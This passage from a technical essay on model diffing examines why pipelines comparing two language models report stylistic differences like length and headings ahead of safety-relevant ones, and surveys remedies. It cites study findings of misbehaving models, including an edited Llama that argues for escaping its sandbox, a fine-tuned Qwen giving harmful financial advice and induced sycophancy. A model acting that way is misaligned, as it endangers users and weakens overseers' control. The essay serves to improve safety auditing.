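The set of features may also lack those a safety auditor wants to find, since Goodfire, which supplied it, has said that it removed many harmful features. Deleting the stylistic features doesn't fix this, so an auditor would need an autoencoder that still has its harmful features or would have to combine this method with another.

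A language model could do similar filtering without an autoencoder. In one of the pipelines that Jiang and colleagues built for comparison, the proposer gives each difference a category, such as "Style", "Content" or "Accuracy". An auditor could set aside the "Style" differences before the clustering or summary. This would save space in the final report, but it can't help if the proposer detected only stylistic differences.

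### When the style follows from the substance

The main objection to conditioning is that the stylistic difference may result from the change the auditor is looking for. If answers became shorter because the model stopped giving warnings, comparing only answers of equal length removes the evidence.

Suppose both models write 200 words in reply to every question, and the old model adds a 100-word warning to 80% of its answers while the new one adds it to only 20%. If "long" means 300 words, 80% of the old model's answers are long and 20% of the new one's are, as in the first worked example. Every long answer from either model contains a warning, and no short answer does. The two models' warning rates are therefore the same within each length, even though the new model has dropped three quarters of its warnings and is otherwise unchanged.

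The adjusted gap is zero in both examples, but length is the cause only in the first, and an auditor can't tell from the adjustment which situation they are in. Dubois and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the influence of length on their judge is a bias to remove. This is reasonable for AlpacaEval, because the judge's preference for long answers isn't part of a model's quality, but an auditor looking for missing warnings can't assume the same. Arena's *sentiment control* acknowledges a similar difficulty with adjusting for sentiment, since positive wording may go together with better answers and removing its effect could remove some of the quality too.

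The best reply is to report the raw and adjusted results side by side. The raw result describes what users will get. In the first worked example, they will see caveats in 18% of answers instead of 42%, and someone who needed a missing warning is just as badly off even though brevity caused the omission. The adjusted result indicates whether anything changed beyond length. A gap that remains after adjustment deserves attention first, but one that disappears still needs an explanation. When proposing hypotheses, an auditor should likewise run the proposer on both the original and the matched or rewritten answers, and keep both lists.

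The fine-tuned Gemma model shows why the raw result matters. Its responses lost their AI disclaimer and much of their length and formatting. The disclaimer takes about ten words, so its loss can't explain the missing headings and explanations. The training may instead have taught the model to be brief, and the model may have dropped the disclaimers as a result. Conditioning on length could then remove the disclaimers from the list of differences, even though users would still not see them.

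An auditor can test the objection by deleting the warnings from both models' answers and measuring the lengths again. If the answers are now equally long, the missing warnings caused the difference, and the auditor shouldn't adjust for length. In the Qwen comparison, the average answer shrank by about 428 tokens. Even if every original answer had contained two 50-token warnings, losing them would account for less than a quarter of that. Most of the difference must have another source, so conditioning on length is easier to justify there, provided the auditor can find enough answers of similar length.

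## Asking for differences beyond a baseline description

A baseline description lists the differences already found, such as "Model B gives shorter answers and rarely uses headings", and the auditor then asks what else differs. The list can include differences that are hard to measure, such as a patronising tone, whereas conditioning on a stylistic difference requires measuring it, for example by word count or the presence of headings. The list can also include substantive findings, so an auditor who already knows that a model gives risky financial advice can add that and look for the next problem.

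The training's stated purpose can also serve as a baseline. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, looked for safety changes whether or not the training aimed at them. They collected 213 fine-tuned models, measured how much each one's willingness to comply with harmful requests had changed in 13 categories, and trained a small add-on that makes a model report its own changes. The add-on also worked, to a degree, on models and categories outside its training data. But it needs access to the model's weights, and the researchers chose the categories, so the result doesn't show whether a proposer that reads two models' answers would notice an unexpected change.

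### Giving the proposer the list

The simplest method is to put the list in the proposer's prompt and ask for differences that it doesn't cover. In the kettle example, if "Model B is more concise" is already on the list, the proposer may move on to the missing warning about fumes, or it may count the missing warning as part of being concise and report nothing. Wording the list narrowly should reduce this risk. "Model B is less detailed" covers almost anything that model B leaves out, so a better entry is "Model B uses fewer words to make the same points", which doesn't cover a missing point.

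No published work seems to test the list on its own. VibeCheck uses one in its later rounds, showing GPT-4o the existing axes and asking for differences they don't capture. The prompt allows completely new axes but also encourages finer-grained versions of the old ones. Its examples are "Use of Exclamation Points" when "Enthusiasm" is already on the list, and "Use of Slang" when "Cultural Context" is. Both move from a general trait to a surface feature. If "shorter answers" is on the list, a proposer that follows this pattern could report missing introductions, fewer examples and no closing summary. These might all be true, but an auditor would learn little from them.

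New axes can also repeat existing ones. Dunlap and colleagues found that this happened often, so they added a step in which GPT-4o removes any axis that would give a user no new information. This step should remove "is more concise" when "gives shorter answers" is already on the list. It is less likely to remove finer-grained versions of an existing axis, since each adds a detail.

### VibeCheck's repeated rounds

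VibeCheck also changes which answers the proposer reads. After the first round, it fits a logistic regression that uses the judges' verdicts to predict which model wrote which answer. GPT-4o then looks for new axes on the pairs that the regression gets wrong, with the existing axes in its prompt. VibeCheck applies the same filters to the new axes as to the old ones and adds those that pass to the list.

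In the comparison of Llama-3-70b with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the axes from one round identified the model in 68.68% of held-out pairs, and the axes from three rounds in 80.34%. Dunlap and colleagues also had GPT-4o list ten common differences between language models without reading any answers. That generic list identified the model in 72.10% of pairs, more than the axes from one round.

Part of the improvement may come from reading more pairs, since three rounds cover 60 instead of 20. The published comparison doesn't test this with a version that uses 60 random pairs. Higher accuracy also doesn't mean that the later rounds found substantive differences. Most of the ten final axes concern things such as tone, bold type, humour and personal pronouns. Only two, about commenting on ethics and admitting limitations, are arguably substantive, and the list doesn't show which round produced them.

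### What the misclassified pairs contain

After one round on Llama, the regression still got almost a third of the pairs wrong, which left plenty to read. A fine-tuned model can be much easier to recognise. Suppose length alone identifies the model in 95% of 1,000 pairs, so that only 50 go to the next round. If harmful advice appears in 3.4% of pairs, as it did for the fine-tuned Qwen model, and is independent of length, the number of pairs that contain it and get a second look is

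$$1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.034 = 1.7.$$

The full set has 34.

The 95% is an assumption, and the length verdicts from Kempf and colleagues' judge give a milder result. The judge named the wrong model in 4.8% of all pairs and found no difference in 17.4%. A classifier would have to guess on that 17.4% and would get about half of those pairs wrong. That makes 135 misclassified pairs in 1,000, of which four or five would contain harmful advice. An exact token count would probably identify the model more often than the judge did, because the average lengths are so far apart.

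If we assume independence, harmful advice is as common among the misclassified pairs as anywhere else. A second round on those pairs gives the proposer another chance, but 20 fresh pairs from the whole set would give it the same chance, and the whole set takes much longer to run out.

A more serious problem is that misclassified pairs are the ones that style fails to separate, and these need not differ in substance. Some will come from questions that leave little room for either kind of difference, such as what the capital of Australia is. Suppose instead that someone asks how to invest a redundancy payment. The old model writes six careful paragraphs, and the new one writes a single line recommending that they put everything into one stock. The regression classifies this pair correctly because of the length difference, so the proposer never sees it again, even though it contains the most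 dangerous answer in the set.

VibeCheck's stopping rule adds to this problem because the search stops sooner when the stylistic difference is stronger. VibeCheck starts another round only if the misclassified pairs outnumber the pairs it reads per round, normally 20. With a set of 250 pairs, 95% accuracy would leave 12 or 13 misclassified, and the search would end. In Dunlap and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o with Llama-405b on maths problems, five axes covering features such as headings, notation and conciseness identified the model in 97.09% of pairs. At that accuracy, even the 436 pairs for discovery and testing combined would leave only about 13 errors, too few for a second round, though Dunlap and colleagues had set this comparison to a single round anyway.

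An auditor can avoid most of this by keeping the list in the prompt and giving the proposer fresh random pairs, or pairs from one topic at a time. The list then specifies what to ignore, and no answer is excluded because of its length.

### How much a new finding adds

The regression also suggests a way to measure what a new finding contributes. Let $B$ be the baseline findings and $L(B)$ the average log loss of a classifier that uses them to predict which model wrote which answer. (Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct model, so it is zero when the classifier is certain and right.) The gain from a new finding $h$ is

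$$\text{gain}(h \mid B) = L(B) - L(B \cup \{h\}).$$

This handles restatement well. If the baseline already includes "gives shorter answers", then "is more concise" gets nearly the same verdicts, so its gain is close to zero.

But frequent differences still score higher on this measure, because a rare one leaves most predictions unchanged. The table compares two findings from Kempf and colleagues, a hypothesis about headings from their Gemini comparison and the one about harmful advice from Qwen. The frequencies and accuracies are theirs. The other columns are calculations that assume both are new findings about the same two models, length already identifies the model in 95% of pairs, and neither finding depends on length.

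| New finding | Frequency | Accuracy | Separability | Gain | Gain per pair where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses clear headings and sections | 87.4% | 70.0% | 0.35 | 0.0140 | 0.016 |
| Gives harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 | 0.0067 | 0.199 |

Headings have twice the gain of harmful advice. This is still better than separability, which scores headings ten times higher, because log loss gives more credit for certainty. Dividing each finding's gain by its frequency ranks harmful advice above headings, but the result for a very rare finding then depends on a few verdicts.

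Taking the harmful advice into account barely changes accuracy. Length gets 50 pairs in 1,000 wrong, and the harmful advice can correct only 1.7 of them. Accuracy therefore rises from 95% to 95.17%, a gain of less than one pair in a test set of 500. Dunlap and colleagues report that after three to five rounds, new axes no longer significantly reduce the error rate. Stopping there is reasonable if the goal is to recognise a model, but a rare and serious difference could still remain.

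A low gain can also mean either that a finding restates the baseline or that it describes a separate difference that occurs alongside it. Suppose reckless advice appears only in answers of under 20 words, and the old model never writes answers that short. Length then identifies the model in every pair with reckless advice, so the advice adds nothing to the prediction. Its gain is zero, the same as for "is more concise", although it is the finding the auditor most needs. Gain measures how much a finding helps to identify which model wrote an answer, but the auditor wants to know what the answer recommends. So when the gain is low, somebody has to read both descriptions to decide whether the finding merely restates the baseline.

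### Fitting the descriptions together

*Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents the most thorough method for finding descriptions that complement each other. Each description is a statement that is true or false of a text, such as "discusses the U.S. Election", and a statistical model uses the true-or-false values to account for the data. To compare two language models, the statistical model could be a regression that predicts which of them wrote a text. Zhong, Wang and colleagues define a description's usefulness as how much worse the statistical model fits without it, which is essentially what the description adds to all the others.

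The method starts with a full set of descriptions and improves it over ten rounds. In each round, it finds the least useful description and looks for a replacement while holding the others fixed. It computes the direction in text-embedding space that best accounts for what the other descriptions leave unexplained. A language model then reads texts sorted along that direction and suggests what the ones at the far end have in common. The method tries the five suggestions that best match the direction and keeps the one that most improves the fit.

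This search uses all the texts, unlike VibeCheck's later rounds. The short, reckless answer about the redundancy payment would therefore stay in the data, but it would have little influence on the direction if the regression already classified it with high confidence.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on data where they knew the correct descriptions. In one test, they defined 20 classes of news articles by topic, location and language. They scored the results by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and here measures how well the method's descriptions pick out the same texts as the correct ones.

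| Method | F1, news classes | F1, average of five clustering tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Language model simply lists descriptions | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Without the replacement rounds | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Full method | 0.73 | 0.64 |

This is decent evidence that looking for what the current descriptions don't explain recovers more of a known set than asking once. However, GPT-3.5 suggested the descriptions, so the gap might be smaller with a newer model.

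The true descriptions were also fairly common. In their detailed clustering example, each listed topic covered 6% to 8% of the texts, and the method still described animals and plants with a single phrase. They concede that the descriptions are sometimes redundant. They also applied the method to language models, but to find the kinds of question on which people preferred Llama-3-70B's answers to Claude 3 Opus's, rather than how the answers differed. Llama did better on open-ended questions and worse on technical questions and queries containing code, two descriptions that overlap a good deal.

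The replacement step is risky for an auditor because harmful advice has half the gain of headings in the earlier table, so the method would discard it first. Anyone who adapts this approach to model diffing should record every description it discards.

### Telling the old model to imitate the new one

The auditor can also turn the baseline description into an instruction for the old model. If the new model gives short answers without headings, the auditor tells the old model to answer in one or two plain sentences, then compares the new model's answers with those. The known differences should shrink or disappear in the answers themselves. This method requires no training and keeps every prompt in the comparison.

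Telling the old model to be brief could also help show whether brevity explains a warning missing from the new model's output. If the old model still gives the warning, brevity alone doesn't explain its absence.

There seems to be no published test of this form of model diffing either. The closest work, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), goes in the opposite direction and searches for the instruction. It studies subliminal learning. For example, a "teacher" model with a system prompt to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers may come to prefer cats too, although the numbers have no visible connection to cats.

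Hu and colleagues try to recover the teacher's prompt from the numbers. If $s^*$ is the true prompt and $s$ is any other, the expected loss of the original model on the data is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big).$$

The first term is the teacher's randomness and doesn't depend on $s$. The second measures how far the model's behaviour under $s$ is from its behaviour under $s^*$. It is never negative, so no prompt can do better than the true one. If an instruction accounted for the whole difference between two models, enough answers would in principle identify that instruction.

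SALVE first learns a "soft prompt", a set of vectors that replaces the words of the system prompt. It then prompts the model to recite its system prompt and builds the recitation sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data. The loss was 0.523 with no prompt, 0.437 with the recovered prompts and 0.410 with the true ones, so the recovered prompts reduced the loss about three quarters as much as the true ones did. The right animal appeared in 18 of the 20 recovered prompts. The model showed the preference 88% of the time with the recovered prompts, 98% with the true ones and 4% with none.

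So a few sentences can reproduce most of a change in behaviour, at least when a prompt caused the change. But a description can fit well and still omit the important part. Another search method found prompts with a loss of 0.452, which closes more than 60% of the gap, but all 20 were gibberish and none named the animal.

SALVE was much less reliable when the researchers gave the teacher its preference by altering its internal state. In about a third of those runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but discarded that prompt. Hu and colleagues think a more generic prompt sometimes fitted the data better, and they warn that a single prompt may capture only the most salient effects of a dataset.

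In one of their examples, style very much seems to displace substance. They selected preference data that made every model they trained on it more sycophantic, then ran SALVE on the same data. One of the prompts recovered with Qwen2.5-7B called for a friendly, playful tone, with "short sentences and lots of punctuation". A language model that read this prompt and guessed at the behaviour behind it failed to identify sycophancy in all ten attempts. Other runs did better, including one whose prompt contained "I will only compliment you". The search produced a description of style even though it rewarded prompts only for fitting the data and involved no proposer deciding what to mention.

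Hu and colleagues suggest prompt-based model diffing for future work. An auditor could treat the new model's answers as the dataset and search for the prompt that makes the old model most likely to write them. This search requires the old model's weights, but an auditor who writes the instruction by hand only needs to be able to set a system prompt.

A handwritten instruction works only if the old model follows it. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) reports that base models consistently failed to answer in a conversational tone when instructed to in the system prompt, while fine-tuned versions quickly learned to. Some of these models were small, and a stronger model would probably do better, but an auditor should still measure the imitation's length and layout before using it. If the imitation is still twice as long as the new model's output,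 the proposer will report the length difference again.

Imitation can also introduce new differences. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, trained two models to choose paranoid reactions to everyday situations. In a small, qualitative comparison, an original model instructed to act paranoid added refusals and disclaimers that the fine-tuned version lacked. The same could happen if an auditor tells the old model to give reckless financial advice. The proposer would then report that one model refuses more often, but the instruction would have caused that difference. It is therefore safer to put only the stylistic part of the baseline into the instruction and give the proposer the rest as a list.

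## Asking for a particular kind of difference

An auditor can use a baseline description to tell the proposer what to leave out, and can also ask it to look for a particular kind of difference, such as changes in the advice a model gives or in what it refuses. The request can still be broad enough to turn up surprises, while making clear whether the auditor cares more about risky advice or about bullet points.

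### Stating the goal in the prompt

*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added a stated goal to the propose-and-verify method. In its example, a doctor compares patients' reports on two drugs to learn about side effects. It would help her to know that patients on drug A mention feelings of paranoia more often, but not that they write longer reports, even if that is true.

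The proposer's prompt contains samples from both sets of texts and a short statement of where the texts came from, who is asking and what they want to know. For two language models, the statement might be: "These are answers by two versions of a chatbot to the same questions. I am a safety auditor and want to know whether they differ in the risks they encourage people to take."

The proposer writes 60 hypotheses. A validator, a smaller model fine-tuned on human judgments, then reads one text at a time and decides whether each hypothesis is true of it. If $T(h, x)$ is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that hypothesis $h$ is true of text $x$, the validity of $h$ is

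$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}[T(h, x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[T(h, x)].$$

A hypothesis that is true of every text in set A and none in set B scores 1. The system drops any hypothesis whose score could easily be due to chance. The goal doesn't affect this score, so it can only influence which hypotheses the proposer writes.

To test that influence, Zhong and colleagues took 100 real problems from business, politics, health and other fields, and had GPT-3 propose hypotheses with and without the goal. Three of the researchers rated the hypotheses without knowing which had been written with the goal. They judged 79% directly relevant with the goal and 52% without it, and rated those written with the goal as more novel and more useful. Crowdworkers saw a much smaller gain in relevance, from 1.44 to 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 2, and their ratings hardly correlated with the researchers'.

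### A benchmark with a planted distraction

The more useful test for an auditor is a synthetic benchmark called SynD5, in which each pair of text sets differs in two ways. Suppose the goal is to find a difference in topic. Every text in set A is in English, and every text in set B is in French. In addition, 60%, 80% or 100% of set A is about sport, and the same share of set B is about art. The correct answer is that set A is about sport, and "is in English" counts as wrong even though it is true and more conspicuous.

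The benchmark tests crowding out directly because it deliberately includes an irrelevant difference that is at least as frequent as the relevant one. In the version without a goal, the system was only asked how the two sets differ. The table shows how often the system's highest-scoring hypothesis was correct. The news problems use real New York Times articles that differ in topic and location.

| Proposer | Problems | With the goal | Without the goal |
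|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | Synthetic | 12% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Synthetic | 27% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | Synthetic | 27% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | News | 61% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | News | 55% | 28% |

Stating the goal helped every time, and usually at least doubled the score. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because a system that isn't given the goal has no way to tell which of two true differences will be scored as correct. But the same problem arises when an auditor makes a general request.

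Even with the goal, GPT-4 failed on almost three quarters of the synthetic problems. Strict marking explains some of these failures. When Zhong and colleagues also accepted answers that were similar to the correct one, GPT-4 scored 53% with the goal and 43% without. The way the final answer was chosen may explain others. The difference in language has a validity of 1, while a topic that covers 60% of set A has a validity of about 0.6 at most. If one of the 60 hypotheses mentions language, it can therefore score higher than every hypothesis about topic and be chosen as the answer. An auditor could prevent this by checking each hypothesis for relevance before comparing scores.

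The relevant difference is easier to find in the benchmark than in a real audit because it appears in at least 60% of the texts in one set, whereas the fine-tuned Qwen model's harmful advice appeared in 3.4% of pairs. Each set also has only ten texts, so the proposer is unlikely to miss the difference through bad sampling. In some problems, the distraction is the topic rather than the style, and the goal is to find the genre or language.

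On larger sets, the original pipeline trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart and starts with the texts that are easiest to classify. With two chatbots, those are probably the answers with the length and layout most typical of each. This could also work against an auditor, so random samples would be safer.

The proposers in these tests are several generations old, so the gain may be larger or smaller with newer models. A newer model might find more without being given the goal, or it might make better use of the goal. Pope and colleagues used GPT-5 and prompted it to focus on content and meaning "more than stylistic or formatting differences". Their results, discussed below, contain a good deal of substance, but neither of their two experiments on the proposal step varied this instruction, so they don't show how much it contributed.

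### "Interesting" differences between Gemini models

Google DeepMind gave its diffing agent a much more general prompt, asking for differences that are systematic, general and "interesting", defined as novel or surprising and valuable to an AI researcher. The prompt doesn't mention values, harm or refusals. The researchers compared three pairs of Gemini models and got nearly 50 findings per pair, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the three most interesting for each pair. The last column classifies each difference by the editor's test and by what it could affect.

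| Models | Difference | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | One computes Fibonacci numbers by matrix exponentiation, the other by a method called fast doubling | Content |
| | One puts emojis in enthusiastic speeches and diary entries | Style |
| | One often adds crisis-line details when it refuses a request about weapons or violence | Safety |
| 2.0 and 2.5 Flash-Lite | One ends every answer with an extra line break | Style |
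| | One often follows new code with the heading "Key improvements and explanations:" | Style |
| | One always refuses unsafe requests with a stock sentence, while the other sometimes complies and otherwise explains its refusal | Safety |
| 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | One always meets an exact word or character count | Capability |
| | One gives stories about a brave worker only male heroes, many of them called Elias Thorne | Content |
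| | One misreads line breaks in pasted Python code and overlooks an error | Capability |

Three of the nine differences are stylistic, two are about safety, and four are about capability or content. Some are borderline. The stock heading falsely implies that there was an earlier version of the code to improve, and the all-male heroes could matter to someone who studies bias.

So a general request can turn up differences that matter for safety, even though only one of the agent's 50 starting prompts was written to test refusals. An auditor would want the finding about Flash-Lite, because a model that sometimes complies with unsafe requests has changed in substance.

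But the request doesn't prioritize such a finding. An extra line break was among the top three of almost 50 findings, perhaps because the model added it even when told not to. The comparison of 2.5 Flash with 3 Flash had no safety finding in its top three. Some of the roughly 140 unpublished findings may concern advice or values, and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have rated the line break more interesting. Kempf and colleagues' interestingness ratings had the same weakness.

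An auditor could easily rerun the selection with a different question, such as which three findings would matter most if the model were giving medical or financial advice. This wouldn't recover a difference that the agent never reported. To find such a difference, the auditor has to change the request before the agent starts, especially since each run can end with its first validated finding.

### One hypothesis per topic

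An auditor can also direct the search by choosing which questions to ask. Pope and colleagues sorted their prompts into groups and asked for a separate hypothesis about each group. The prompts came from three collections, Persona, TruthfulQA and BOLD. Persona contains statements on 135 subjects, such as narcissism, gun rights or the desire for power, and the model answers whether it would say each one. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and BOLD contains unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. Persona's subjects served as its groups. For the other two collections, the researchers used an embedding model and a clustering algorithm to form 15 groups from TruthfulQA and 50 from BOLD.

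GPT-5 writes the hypotheses, and a cheaper model tests each one on answers to other prompts from the same group. Proposing and testing a hypothesis costs about $0.09, or roughly $18 for all 200 groups, not counting the cost of generating the answers.

The pipeline then takes each hypothesis that passes and tests it on answers from the other groups. If it works about as well there, the difference is general. If it works only in its own group, the difference is local, and a search over all the prompts at once could easily have missed it.

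The Llama model with ten edited facts is a clear example. Some of the edits made it associate people with Tirana, the capital of Albania, or with Tajikistan. In one group of BOLD prompts about entertainers, the edited model described the entertainers as political figures, often with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. The AUC was 0.88 within this group and 0.56 elsewhere (0.5 is chance).

Another, more worrying local difference appeared on prompts about escaping a sandbox (a restricted environment for running an AI safely). The original model treated the sandbox as a technical safety measure, while the edited model more often described it as imprisonment and argued for escape. This hypothesis passed with an AUC of only 0.58 on these prompts, and it scored 0.49 elsewhere, no better than guessing. By comparison, a hypothesis that the edited model adopts the voice of a clinical questionnaire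 scored 0.73 in its own group and 0.61 elsewhere. In a single list sorted by AUC, the sandbox finding would have been near the bottom.

Pope and colleagues report the following averages over three runs. The "distilled" model is a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, and the "unlearned" one was trained to forget Harry Potter.

| Changed model | Persona (135 groups) | BOLD (50 groups) | TruthfulQA (15 groups) |
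|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 108 hypotheses passed | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten facts edited | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearned | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The findings from BOLD about the unlearned model describe unfinished sentences, vaguer answers and more factual errors, but never mention Harry Potter. The findings therefore depend heavily on the choice of prompts, and it can be hard to guess which ones will work. In the earlier experiment with 36 personas, prompts about wanting a large following revealed 95% of the other personas, while prompts about being politically conservative revealed 41%.

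GPT-5 grouped the hypotheses about the distilled model into 19 themes. Only two, staying on topic and using cautious qualifiers instead of absolute statements, come under the heading "Style and Focus". Two more, about visible step-by-step reasoning and turning prompts into quizzes, are arguably stylistic too. Most of the rest concern topics such as honesty, power-seeking, harm and human oversight.

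But counting themes makes the results look more substantive than they are, because GPT-5 can base a theme on any number of hypotheses. It cites 26 hypotheses for staying on topic and 10 for rejecting harm. For the model with edited facts, it cites 40 for the theme that the model turns open questions into quizzes and rating scales.

The grouping isn't the only reason for the substantive findings either, because Persona's statements about values largely serve the same purpose as a stated goal. The instruction to prefer content over style may also have helped.

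Grouping mostly helps with sampling. If all the Qwen model's harmful advice came from a group of 100 prompts about money, a sample of 20 pairs from that group would contain about seven examples. But most of the 20 pairs would probably also differ in length. The proposer would still have to choose between reporting the harmful advice and reporting the length difference, and because it writes only one hypothesis per group, it could in principle report shorter answers in every group.

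Pope and colleagues reduce this risk with a form of baseline description. During the search, the pipeline makes a summary list of the themes it has already found and tells GPT-5 to look for something else. When they ran the search without this list, 124 hypotheses passed for the distilled model instead of 117, with an average AUC of 0.76 instead of 0.70, probably because GPT-5 kept returning to the easiest differences. The list made the hypotheses' vocabulary slightly more varied. This is a small test of a baseline list on its own, but they didn't measure whether the list made the findings more substantive.

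It therefore makes sense for an audit to combine the methods, first grouping the prompts by topic and then asking within each group about changes in advice, claims or refusals.

### What a narrower request misses

Asking for a particular kind of difference loses part of the benefit of an open search. A proposer told to look for changes in values will miss some of the things a fixed evaluation would miss. Nobody would have thought to ask whether editing ten facts had made a model focus on Albanian politics. A proposer asked about harm might also have left out the Python error in the Gemini comparison, which a developer would want to know about.

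The request doesn't filter strictly, however. In Zhong and colleagues' test on real problems, 12% of the hypotheses written with a goal were still irrelevant to it. An auditor can't rely on these irrelevant hypotheses to reveal unexpected differences, but running the proposer twice, once with the general request and once with the specific one, takes little compute. The findings from the general run should go in a separate list, because the stylistic ones would push the others down again in a merged list sorted by frequency.

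The question can also be narrower or broader. Asking "Does model B recommend riskier investments?" is close to running a fixed evaluation. Asking "How do the models differ in what they advise, assert or refuse?" excludes most layout differences but still lets the proposer find a problem that the auditor hadn't imagined.

### Reading misalignment into noise

A proposer told to look for bad values may also find them where there are none. Suppose an auditor compares a model with itself, and 5% of its answers contain reckless advice. In a sample of 20 pairs, one side will have at least two more reckless answers than the other about a quarter of the time. A proposer given a general request might ignore such a small imbalance, but one asked about recklessness may well report it.

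The results for the unlearned Llama model suggest how readily a proposer describes weak differences. GPT-5 wrote a hypothesis for each of the 135 Persona groups, and none passed validation. One rejected hypothesis was that the unlearned model generally resists outside changes to its goals. This would be alarming if true, but the hypothesis had an AUC of 0.57 within the group and 0.45 elsewhere. The two models aren't identical, so a few of the 135 hypotheses may describe real differences that were too weak to confirm. Still, an auditor who read the hypotheses without the test results would have been badly misled.

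Validation is therefore more important when the request names something bad, but the validator can share the proposer's bias. Zhong and colleagues warned their human raters about a halo effect, in which "Really love the flight!!" might seem to confirm that a passenger liked the breakfast. In the same way, a judge might call an answer reckless because it is curt. Zhong and colleagues also picked 21 hypotheses that their validator had accepted and that looked likely to hold up. Human ratings confirmed 13, and for all 13 the validator had estimated a larger difference than the raters did. For example, it estimated a difference of 0.19 in how often two presidents' speeches called illegal immigrants criminals, while the raters' estimate was 0.09.

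The number of hypotheses that pass also depends on the validator. When Pope and colleagues replaced theirs with a small Gemini model, the average number that passed for the model with edited facts fell from 29 to 14 per prompt collection. With every validator, however, the distilled model came out as the most changed and the unlearned one as the least.

Google DeepMind tested for false findings by giving its agent two identical models. It reports that the agent seldom claimed a difference, and expects that using separate agents to propose and validate findings would lower the rate further. This suggests that a general request for differences leads to few false findings, although the agent's cautious instructions probably helped.

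In one of the agent's published mistakes, the researchers had told one model to use British English when a prompt contained spelling errors. The agent instead reported that this model wouldn't acknowledge being Gemini when asked, while the other would. The question "Are you Gemini?" contains no spelling errors, so the two models should have behaved alike. The reported difference may be due to chance or to an extra instruction not to reveal the system prompt. An auditor looking for dishonesty could easily mistake it for evidence that the model conceals its identity.

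The check on identical models used only the general request, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would falsely report a difference when asked about values, deception or harm. An auditor can measure this by collecting two sets of answers from the old model, labelling them A and B, and running the whole pipeline on them with the specific request. Any difference the agent reports is false. If it reports three changes in values in this test and four between the old model and the new one, there is little reason to trust the four until someone has read the answers behind them.

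## Ranking findings by safety relevance instead of frequency

After a pipeline proposes and tests hypotheses, the auditor must decide which to read first. Sorting them by frequency can leave a serious finding near the bottom even if every earlier step worked. The Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice is a good example, because the proposer that Kempf and colleagues used did report the harmful advice.

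### The Qwen findings in order of the combined score

The table shows three of the published results as approximate numbers of pairs out of 500. The combined score introduced earlier is the number in favour minus the number against, divided by 500.

| Finding about fine-tuned Qwen | Pairs in favour | Pairs against | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much shorter answers | 389 | 24 | 0.73 |
| False or invented information | 139 | 56 | 0.17 |
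| Unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 17 | 0 | 0.034 |

Harmful advice ranks last, with a score about a twentieth of the score for length. It would probably be near the bottom of a full report, since the frequencies of all the hypotheses in this experiment were spread widely between 0 and 100%. This ranking is calculated from the published numbers, and Kempf and colleagues don't rank their findings this way.

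They report frequency and accuracy separately so that auditors can filter for what they need, such as rare differences that nearly always point to the same model. But ranking by accuracy alone doesn't work well either. It would put harmful advice first here, at 100%, but it would rank a trivial hypothesis just as high if it applied to a single pair and happened to be right.

### Strong evidence for a rare finding

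A frequency of 3.4% sounds weak, but all 17 verdicts named the fine-tuned model. If the two models were equally likely to give harmful advice, each verdict would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the chance of 17 heads in a row is

$$0.5^{17} \approx 0.0000076,$$

or about 8 in a million. The pipeline had fixed the direction of the hypothesis on other prompts, so it couldn't have picked whichever model came out worse. Even if it had tested 100 hypotheses, the chance that any of them would do this well by luck would be below one in a thousand.

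The evidence gets weaker quickly as a behaviour becomes rarer. A behaviour that appears in 1% of 500 pairs yields only five verdicts, and five coin flips all land on heads about 3% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, there would be about 20 verdicts. An auditor who sees a worrying result in a handful of pairs should therefore collect more answers before dismissing it.

The coin calculation rules out luck but not a biased judge. A judge that mistakes curt answers for dangerous ones would also give 17 verdicts in one direction. A person can check for this mistake by reading the 17 pairs, which takes much less time than reading the 413 pairs about length.

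### Why the interestingness score doesn't solve the problem

Ranking by the interestingness ratings, which are based on novelty and specificity as well as impact, would move length to the bottom of the three. But it would also put false information (3.33) above harmful advice (2.67).

The score also depends heavily on wording. The sparse autoencoder method's broader hypothesis about harmful advice, which mentions "overly confident" solutions, scored 4.33. That is 1.66 points above the plain statement of harm, while harmful advice and shorter answers were only 1 point apart. Part of the 1.66-point difference may reflect content, since the two descriptions of harm aren't equivalent. But both describe roughly the same problem in the same model, and an auditor who had only the plain version could easily leave the problem until later.

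Scores for hypotheses about false information vary similarly. The hypothesis that the fine-tuned Gemma model confidently makes things up scored 4.0, while a false-information hypothesis about Qwen scored 3.33.

The rater should therefore answer a narrower question, such as how badly someone could be hurt by following the advice. It would also help to give the rater several of the answers behind a hypothesis instead of only the sentence that summarises them. The rating would then depend less on whether the proposer wrote "harmful advice" or "overly confident solutions". There seems to be no published test of these suggestions in model diffing.

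### Severity, credibility and separate lists

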